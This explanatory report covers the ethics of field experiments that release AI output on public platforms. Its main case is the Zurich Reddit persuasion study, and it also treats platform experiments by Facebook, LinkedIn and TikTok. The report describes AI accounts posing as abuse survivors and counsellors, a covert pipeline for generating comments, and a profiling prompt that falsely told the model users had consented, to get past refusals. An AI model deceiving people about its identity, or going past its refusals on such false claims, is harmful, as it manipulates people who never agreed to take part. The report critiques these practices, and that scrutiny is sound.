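# Rules for safety research that releases AI output onto live public platforms

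## What does it mean to test AI output on a live public platform?

In a live-platform test of AI output, researchers put AI-written text, AI-made images or a self-directed AI system onto a website or service that the public is using, and record what happens. This is a field experiment, a study that changes something in people's ordinary surroundings and measures what they do. Researchers can instead use a copy, such as a mock news feed, a questionnaire with posts pasted into it, or a simulated forum populated by software. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, a comparison of ways to experiment on social media, that in many live studies neither the platform nor its users know that a study is under way. An experiment is covert if its subjects are not told about it before or during the study, and the sharpest disputes in this field have been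 over covert experiments.

The practice comes in three forms. The first is the persuasion study, in which an AI system argues with people and researchers measure whether they change their minds. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), University of Zurich researchers ran one with undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the forum's moderators called it an "unauthorized experiment."

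An audit gives a platform or institution controlled inputs to see how it behaves. Large platforms have promised to label AI-made images and videos. In October 2025, the news outlet Indicator tested this by publishing 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos and found the labelling still inconsistent. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube now caught everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

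In an agent deployment, an AI system acts on its own among the public. For example, a laboratory might give an agent a browser, an email account and the instruction to raise money for a charity, then log what it does for a week. The agent would email strangers without a researcher making each decision.

### Subjects, bystanders and the Belmont principles

A subject is a person whom the researchers treat, or whose data they collect and analyse. In the United States, the legal definition is in the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Under the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) page *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a living person becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains information through "intervention or interaction" with them and studies it. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes,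 so the investigator never has to meet the subject. Slipping an AI comment into a discussion and analysing how a particular user responds would seem to fit.

A bystander is anyone else the study affects, such as the reader who finds the thread a month later, the moderator who has to clean it up, or the volunteer software maintainer who answers an agent's email. Indicator's audits had few if any subjects, since the reporters were measuring labels, but people presumably scrolled past the hundreds of synthetic pictures and clips, and those people were bystanders. Sometimes it is unclear whether a person is a subject or a bystander. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) took public posts from before 2020, altered some of them with AI, and asked paid participants to judge the results. The participants were plainly subjects. The researchers did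 not ask the people who had written the posts for consent, on the ground that the posts were public.

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that the board confirms that the risks are as low as possible and that the remaining risk is reasonable given the likely benefit. It also checks that anyone could understand the consent forms. They add that such boards are far more common in North America than elsewhere.

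American boards work from three principles that a national commission set out in 1979 in *The Belmont Report* and that HHS still describes as the basis of its regulations. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep turning to whoever is easiest to reach or manipulate.

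In a footnote, the commissioners declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" and left the matter to a successor body. They did not define the phrase, which in the 1970s usually meant trials of public programmes such as income support, so the footnote is weak grounds for allowing experiments on forums. Still, they were writing about settings where a researcher can normally count the people present.

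Informed consent puts the principle of respect for persons into practice. Researchers tell people what will happen to them, why, and at what risk, make sure they understand, and leave them free to refuse or quit. A waiver of consent is a review board's permission to skip this process.

Deception means giving subjects a false picture through a lie or an omission. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI comment can do both if it gives honest, strong reasons but misleads readers about who wrote it.

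Debriefing means telling subjects afterwards what the researchers did and why, ideally with a chance to withdraw their data. The LinkedIn study is a mild and fairly typical case of omission plus debriefing. Participants knew they were in a study and could leave, but they learned only at the end that AI had altered some of the posts, because knowing earlier would have changed the judgement being studied. A covert experiment withholds much more, since its subjects do not know that there is a study.

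The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from subjects only if the research truly needs it, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief subjects when appropriate. Under the report, researchers should also distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

Under the federal definition, a study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The comparison with daily life is hard to apply online. On a forum where strangers already mislead and insult one another, a researcher can argue that one more dubious comment adds no risk. The definition gives a review board little guidance on whether to compare the study with how people on the forum actually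 behave or with how they are supposed to behave under its rules.

### The case for live tests

People behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. It is a particular problem in persuasion research, because participants who know that the study is about changing minds may resist, or may go along to please the researchers. Covert field experiments largely avoid this problem. They also have high ecological validity, meaning that their conditions closely match real life. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate live experiments high on ecological validity and surveys and simulations low. The ratings are their own judgements on a three-step scale, and their comparison leaves out participants' welfare, so it can help researchers choose a method but can't establish whether a given experiment is acceptable.

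Laboratory findings on persuasion may not hold on a live platform, where people can scroll past or close the tab. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gathered 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people and found AI reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. In their final study, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations. This is strong experimental evidence, but such experiments guarantee that people sit through the argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion studies attitudes under such enforced exposure.

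There are signs that the laboratory effects shrink outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of the superhuman persuasion in these studies at work in the wild. This is only suggestive, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide better evidence from an experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot arguing by stealth moved people far less than one openly persuasive conversation did, so they conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies. Their participants used a chatbot built for the study, though, so the result supports the case for field evidence but not obviously the case for planting AI comments on a public forum.

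Another argument for testing on live platforms is that if independent researchers stay off them, the companies will hold most of the causal evidence about their own products. Condom-Tibau and colleagues write that platforms routinely run large experiments on their own users and seldom disclose them, while outsiders depend on rare and selective partnerships. Audits seem worth the nuisance to platforms, large or small, because it is hard to see how anyone could measure TikTok's labelling without giving TikTok videos of known origin. The argument is weaker for persuasion studies, because researchers can also try to persuade people who have agreed to take part.

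### The case against

People exposed to AI output in a live test did not agree to take part. Someone who spends twenty minutes answering a stranger's painful story might have used that time differently if they had known the stranger was a language model. According to the Belmont Report, withholding information that a person needs for a considered judgement, without compelling reasons, shows a lack of respect for that person. Neither a researcher's good intentions nor a review board's approval changes this. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (2025) points out that researchers can act in good faith, pass ethics review and still run experiments that deceive users or give them no say. The problem is worse in larger studies, because the more people a study reaches, the harder it is to ask them beforehand or find them afterwards.

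The content also stays in a shared space. Sen and colleagues compare this kind of research with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a pathogen under strict conditions. The volunteers consent. The doctors first establish that no other method would give equivalent results, then use the lowest dose that will work and monitor the trial to keep the infection from spreading to outsiders. Researchers can't isolate an AI comment in this way on a public forum. Other users quote it, answer it and build on it, and people who arrive long after the study has ended read it as a person's view.

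Individual consent may not be enough, even where researchers can get it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments from the Reddit experiment, raises the possibility of harm to a community as a whole when an experiment breaches norms its members share. The most natural remedy is community permission, which is agreement from those who run a shared space, such as a forum's moderators, in addition to individual consent.

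Spillover also harms the science. When users in one arm of an experiment reply to users in the other, or an algorithm amplifies the planted posts, researchers can no longer cleanly separate the treatment's direct effect from its knock-on effects. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate live experiments low on this count, so the realism that justifies them comes with less clear results.

The public already sees a lot of undisclosed AI content, some of it malicious. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 cases, 58 of which misrepresented the actions or views of high-profile politicians. A defender of covert tests could cite this content as a justification, but it is a weak one. Other people's deception of forum users is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't give researchers permission to add to it, and researchers, unlike fraudsters, can look for another method.

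### The same post under different rules

A university team with a federal grant might post a short AI-written comment on a town forum, arguing against rent control in the voice of an invented landlord, and analyse how users respond. This is research under the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Unless the study qualifies for an exemption or a waiver of the rule, the university must certify that an IRB has approved it before the work begins.

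Now suppose the company that owns the forum posts the same comment to learn whether it keeps people on the site longer. Those federal duties apply to research that a federal department conducts or supports, so they usually don't cover a company spending its own money. Straub and colleagues (2024) remark in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* that the tests companies constantly run on users often get even less ethical oversight than academic ones. An ordinary product release is even further from research, because the company releases a chatbot or a writing tool for people to use, and whatever it learns is a by-product.

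A political campaign might want the comment for its effect on votes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns already use AI to text voters and sometimes to persuade them. Campaigns must follow election law, but no ethics board reviews their work. The operators of a covert influence campaign also want the effect, but they hide who is behind the message and have no interest in publishing a finding. If the operator is a US agency on an authorised intelligence or defence mission, the Common Rule expressly excludes the activity from its definition of research.

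A forum reader sees the same comment whether a researcher, a company or a campaign posts it. The rules treat these cases differently mostly because of how far the regulation reaches, which depends on who pays for the activity and what it is for. The risk to the reader has little influence on which rules apply. The Belmont Report separates research from medical practice by purpose: a doctor acts for the patient's own good, whereas a researcher acts to gain knowledge. That distinction doesn't explain the difference here, because a company maximising time on site isn't acting for the reader's good either, and nor is a campaign.

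A researcher may face five sets of rules, and meeting one does not mean meeting the rest. Condom-Tibau and colleagues, for example, cite two disputed field experiments that both had ethics approval. An ethics board weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits before the work begins. Consent rules set out what subjects must be told and agree to, and when a board may waive these requirements. A platform's terms of service may forbid bots, automated data collection or manipulated content even where the law allows them. The law governs personal data and, increasingly, platforms and AI systems. In the European Union, it does so through the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Finally, journals and conferences decide whether to publish the findings, after subjects have been exposed.

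## What happened in the 2024–25 AI persuasion experiment on Reddit?

The University of Zurich researchers who put AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView had trouble with all five sets of rules. They submitted their plan to an ethics committee, then ignored much of its advice. They did not ask their subjects for consent, and they broke the forum's ban on AI-written comments. Reddit threatened them with legal action, and they eventually gave up on publishing. They have stayed anonymous.

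The forum suited their purpose because its users mark the replies that persuade them. Someone posts an opinion, and others try to argue them out of it. If a reply persuades the poster to reconsider, the poster awards the reply's author a "delta", after the symbol ∆. The forum had almost four million members at the time, and its past deltas were a record of which arguments had worked.

### The ethics review

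In April 2024 the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences was asked to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project had four studies, one of which would place chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

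The researchers told participants nothing while the experiment ran, and they later acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rules. The committee had no power to stop them. A university spokesperson explained in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), nonetheless states that the committee approved the study, in a sentence that does not mention the committee's requests.

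The committee may also have reviewed a milder study than the one that ran. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) says that the approved plan was to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers then went beyond that plan.

There is also some doubt about whose study it was. The University of Zurich told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. It added that no Zurich researchers or students were working on the project while it ran, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This account is hard to reconcile with the draft, which cites a Zurich ethics approval, and with the formal warning that a Zurich faculty commission later gave the principal investigator. It is unclear whether the principal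 investigator was the lead researcher who left, or what a warning would mean for someone who had already left.

### How the system produced a comment

The accounts posted from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers describe a pipeline of six steps in their draft.

A language model with web search first screened new posts on the forum. It discarded any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the training data of at least one model in use ended then. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.

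In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on old comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

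In every condition, the system drafted sixteen candidate replies, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. A semi-automated account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes, typically about fifteen, presumably because an instant two-hundred-word reply would have looked suspicious.

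In the researchers' design, forum members gave their opinions and the AI argued against them. Some press coverage reverses these roles. Swissinfo, for example, describes bots that supplied opinions for members to argue over.

404 Media printed the instructions for the profiling step, which cast the model as an expert in online profiling and asked it to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and memories of college. They also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers may have added this line because commercial models sometimes refuse to guess a stranger's ethnicity or politics. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals told New Scientist he found it ironic that they had needed to "lie to the LLM", according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment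 on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. A later section covers the questions that this kind of profiling raises under data protection law.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, an analysis of the comments, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed write that the AI agents were instructed to disregard ethical implications while arguing with people. The prompt that 404 Media printed supports a narrower claim, because it covers only the profiling.

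### The invented people

Many of the comments were written as if by people who did not exist. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. In February 2025, under a post about sexual violence against men, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. The comment said that he had been 15 and the woman 22, and that she had targeted other children. Another account wrote "as a Black man" that algorithms and media companies had made Black Lives Matter go viral. A third cited what it had supposedly seen while working at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse.

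If the researchers' account of their review is right, one of them read each of these comments before it was posted. They must have been checking for a fairly narrow set of problems, such as abuse or dangerous advice, and must not have considered a fabricated account of rape harmful or unethical.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that the trauma therapist persona would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But she said that in the committee's place she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or an abuse victim.

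### Did the AI persuade three to six times as well as people?

The draft's main result is that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The table gives the researchers' figures, with the multiples calculated from the unrounded rates. "Experts" are users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

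| Condition | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of human rate | Share of experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 | 98% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 | 96% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 | 75% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 | – |

The study randomly assigned posts to three AI conditions, but not to AI or human commenters, so its headline comparison between AI and humans is observational. The human baseline covers direct replies to posts, regardless of who wrote them or how much effort they made. Each AI comment was the best of sixteen drafts and usually arrived early, when the poster was likely to be reading. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for the time between post and comment. They also counted a human comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies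 beneath it, which favours the humans. Even so, the baseline is closer to the performance of an average commenter than to that of someone trying hard to persuade.

The comparison with experts is better, and its result is more impressive. The conditions still differ, because experts choose which posts to answer and few of them write sixteen drafts. The researchers also suggest that the AI was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk, but a count of forum awards is far too weak as evidence for that claim.

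Missing posts are a bigger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded every post that later disappeared from the forum. If posters who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample overstates the AI's success. It is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the other 583 comments earned any, the AI's rate would be 6.6%, or about 2.4 times the human baseline. So the AI probably did outperform the typical commenter, but the size of its lead is much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

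The cleanest comparison in the study is between the AI conditions. Personalised comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, and the two confidence intervals almost coincide, so the experiment found no clear benefit from inferring people's ethnicity and politics, which was one of the most intrusive things the researchers did. Training a model on the forum's own successful comments roughly halved its success rate.

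Deltas are also a limited measure of persuasion. A delta means that a poster publicly credited a comment with shifting their view, perhaps on a side issue. The researchers did not report measuring anyone's opinion before and after, or checking whether the change lasted. Posters on this forum volunteer to be challenged, so the result may not apply to people who don't. The result also leaves out everyone else who read the thread. Some forum members asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human.

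Later experiments make the direction of the result credible. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more persuasive than skilled humans, and they attributed its advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Speed should matter less on a forum, where a person can spend an evening on a reply, so this explanation may account for only part of the Reddit result.

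### Disclosure and aftermath

On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators, in what they called a disclosure step in the study. The two sides then argued for more than a month, according to a copy of The Atlantic's report in the AI Incident Database. On 26 April the moderators told the forum what had happened. Until then, the people whose posts the AI had answered had no reason to think they had been in an experiment.

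The researchers admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologised for it, but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In a comment on Reddit, they also said that none of the AI comments advocated harmful positions.

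Their point about disclosure gives some reason for not telling individual posters, since an "AI" label would have changed the behaviour under study, but no reason for not telling the moderators. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. They might well have refused this one, but that is a poor excuse for not asking. Hurst would have required a debriefing and the community's permission, which she compares to asking a school's administration before running a study there.

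Posters had invited counterarguments, but on a forum that banned AI comments, so they had reason to expect those arguments to come from people.

The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. They cited the experiment's effect on the community and "serious gaps" in the ethics review. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and did not experiment on anyone. One moderator also argued that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation, since the bots had claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault.

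The university's first response largely sided with the researchers. The faculty's ethics commission said it had investigated and issued the formal warning, but had no power over publication. In a passage the moderators quoted, the university called the insights important and the risks, including trauma, "minimal", and concluded that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

That position changed within the week. On Monday 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and that the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. Reddit banned the accounts. The university then announced that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It promised an investigation and a stricter review process in which its committee would coordinate with online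 communities before experiments began. The researchers issued a "full and deeply felt apology" but maintained that they had acted in good faith. They said they had permanently stopped using the data.

Sources disagree on whether anyone would have noticed the experiment if the researchers hadn't disclosed it. The researchers wrote in their draft that users had never voiced suspicion that AI was writing the comments, and took this as a hint of how well AI botnets might blend into online communities. Tom Bartlett, who covered the case for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that without the disclosure he didn't think any of us would know. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both can be true, since a platform has data that its users don't. If Reddit is right, though, the experiment is weaker evidence that such a campaign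 could escape detection than the researchers suggested. Reddit still refined its detection tools and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human.

The legal consequences remain unclear. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo in 2025 that press reports of profiling pointed to possible violations of data protection law. She had not opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. The table of contents of her office's report for 2025, on datenschutz.ch, has no heading about the case, although an ongoing case might not appear there. No ruling, lawsuit or final report from the university's own investigation has come to light.

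### What the archive contains

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of 1,532 AI comments from 1,515 threads. Press reports give a higher total, such as the 1,783 in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. No published explanation accounts for the difference of 251. The archive holds almost one comment per thread, so it may leave out follow-up replies, or some comments may have disappeared before anyone saved them. Either way, 1,783 is best read as the reported number of comments posted and 1,532 as the number available to examine. The draft's count of 1,061 posts is probably partial, because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

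Reports also differ on the number of accounts. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reported 13 when the story broke, while Jaidka and Ahmed give 33 in their description of the data and 34 elsewhere in the same paper. The 13 may have been the accounts Reddit had not yet caught, which would fit the company's statement that it had found most of them.

Jaidka and Ahmed used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B language model to label every comment in the archive for references to identity, claims to authority and reasoning that exploits common mental shortcuts. They checked the identity labels on a sample of 100 comments and found no systematic errors. Two people checked 400 labels for mental shortcuts and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed regard that figure as an upper bound because they had used the same sample to improve the labelling instructions.

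They found that 1,030 comments, or 67.2%, either referred to the identity of the person or group under discussion or claimed an identity for the writer. References to identity appear in 46.1% of comments and can be innocuous; one comment qualified because it mentioned teenagers. The better measure of false personas is therefore the 657 comments (42.9%) in which the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, a race or a history of abuse. That figure may still undercount deception, because the model labelled 64.7% of comments as appealing to personal experience, which a language model does not have.

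Of the AI comments, 93.3% disagreed with or corrected the poster, often while conceding a point, and 74.8% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with human counterarguments on the forum, most of which make no claim to authority. However, they take the human figures from earlier studies and acknowledge that a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done.

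They describe one mental shortcut, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), as especially prevalent, but by their own count it appears in 24.4% of comments. Another, judging how common something is from a vivid example, appears in 43.8%. The labels describe how a comment argues and cannot establish that the shortcut influenced any reader.

The archive is not enough to determine whether the AI won deltas with its arguments or with its false identities, which may be the most important question about the results. A poster who gives way to someone claiming to be a rape survivor may be deferring to that person's experience, and would have had no reason to do so if they had known the claim was false. Finding out would require comparing the success of comments with and without false identities within each condition. The public release does not record which condition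 a comment belonged to, and the researchers who have that information have promised not to use it.

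## What precedents did earlier experiments on online users set?

For well over a decade before the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment, platforms had been experimenting on their own users without telling them, usually by changing which posts or suggestions they saw. Once language models could write passable prose, people outside the platforms, including the Zurich researchers, also began releasing machine-written text into forums, games and support services. Most arguments for tolerating covert experiments were developed for those run by companies, and they don't apply very well to experiments by outsiders.

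### Experiments that platforms ran on their users

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their news feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included an "I Voted" button and up to six pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 other people got the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 got no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched about six million of these users to public voting records. The message raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points when it included friends' pictures, but had no measurable effect without them. They estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes in total. Most of these came from people whose friends had seen the message, and that part of the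 estimate is less certain.

The University of California, San Diego, had approved the experiment's design, and few people objected at the time, perhaps because most people support encouraging others to vote. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later pointed out that a company could secretly show a voting message only to people likely to support its preferred party. Facebook tested voting messages again in the 2012 presidential election.

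For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people, in a study that made this kind of research notorious. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. In one, software identified friends' posts that contained at least one positive word. Each time a person loaded the feed, the software hid each of those posts with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. The other experiment did the same with negative words. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. A hidden post could still appear on a later visit, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page.

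The researchers then counted the emotional words in what their subjects wrote. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, while psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Subjects who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest change was about a fifth of a word per person. People shown fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less overall, a larger effect that the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

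An average effect this small doesn't rule out harm to somebody who was already depressed, and word counts are a crude measure of how people feel. But even with a very large sample, the result is weak support for "massive-scale" contagion.

Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked at the time, did not review the experiment. According to Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which the journal's editor later attached to the paper, Cornell's reason was that Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes, so it fell outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects. The paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, but only Kramer, the Facebook employee, with running it. Cornell's researchers could therefore help plan an experiment on 689,003 people without Cornell's board having to review it, as long as somebody else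 ran it.

The paper described users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which is required to open an account, as "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes reported in 2014 that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research earlier, hardly anyone would have understood a clause about data use to mean that Facebook might hide friends' positive posts as part of an experiment.

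The backlash did change some practices. In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review panel for sensitive research, and some academics looked for ways to study emotional contagion without intervening. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that the Facebook experiment had manipulated content on a huge scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. They observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared their observations with a statistical model of how people would post without contagion. This method avoids manipulating users, but its results depend on the accuracy of the model, which may leave out other differences between people who see gloomy posts and people who don't.

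LinkedIn's experiment ran longer and had more at stake for its subjects. Between 2015 and 2019, the company varied how many close and distant contacts its "People You May Know" feature suggested to more than 20 million users. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) found that moderately weak ties, people who shared only some contacts with a user, helped most in moving to a new job. Some users therefore got suggestions that were worse for their careers than those other users got, although nobody could have known which ones in advance.

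Although the LinkedIn study had passed an institutional ethics review, *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* groups it with the Facebook study because users were unaware of either, and both could have affected people's wellbeing or job prospects in ways that nobody will fully know. LinkedIn told The New York Times that it had acted consistently with its user agreement. There is no sign that the criticism led the company to change how it tests.

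### TikTok's safety tests

Facebook and LinkedIn were varying ordinary features. TikTok ran its tests on features that were supposed to protect people.

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, summarises a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg had reported on. The company wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning less addictive, and the test ran for up to a year. This was a backtest, in which engineers release a change to nearly everyone and hold a few people back to measure its effect.

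One of the users held back from the newer protection system was a 16-year-old New Yorker who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules, while almost 10% did break them. The document confirms that the protection did not work on his account "by design". It doesn't prove that the newer system would have saved him, but TikTok presumably expected the system to make some difference when it built it.

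It is fairly well established that TikTok ran a backtest, which withheld a new safety measure from some users. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience". TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, which is hard to reconcile with the new version being a safety measure.

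A further allegation became public on 7 October 2026, when a court unsealed parts of New York's lawsuit against TikTok. TikTok's Algo Refresh tool resets a user's recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave a version that did nothing to thousands of people, including teenagers and children, and that they believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working tool to measure how long each group stayed and the effect on advertising revenue. In an internal chat that the state quotes, a TikTok product manager had objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

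No court has ruled on this claim, and TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. But the quotation from the chat is specific, and TikTok did not dispute in its public reply that the placebo tests took place. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. It seems more likely than not that something close to what New York describes happened. It is unknown how many children were involved or whether any were harmed.

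In August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal demanded that TikTok release its full report on the boy's death and asked why the company had put minors in control groups. They also used the case to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act, which was unlikely to pass in that session of Congress (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

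### Outsiders who released machine-written text

Researchers outside a platform can't re-rank users' feeds, so they have to add content to them. Since about 2022, that content has often been text from a language model.

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism, and then used it to run bots on the same board. The bots made more than 30,000 posts without identifying themselves as machines. Kilcher had no ethics approval and little research purpose. He reported that the model scored well on a test of truthfulness, but he could have run that test without posting anything.

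Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University responded with an open letter, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* (2022), which hundreds of researchers signed. They accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but objected that Kilcher had deployed it on people who didn't know what it was. Kilcher regarded the deployment as a prank and replied that nobody had shown any actual harm. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled downloads of it.

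Koko's users were much more vulnerable: they were people in distress who used the service to receive short supportive messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 had helped to write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. The person replying could send the model's draft, edit it or ignore it. Morris reported that recipients rated messages written with the model's help higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved. But he wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, and Koko withdrew the feature.

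Many readers concluded that the recipients had not been told about GPT-3. Morris then said that he had worded his announcement badly and that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. That may be true, but it is hard to see how people could later "learn" something they had known all along. He also argued that the work was exempt from the usual consent requirements, and no ethics board appears to have reviewed it. Koko presented its evidence in a series of tweets, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

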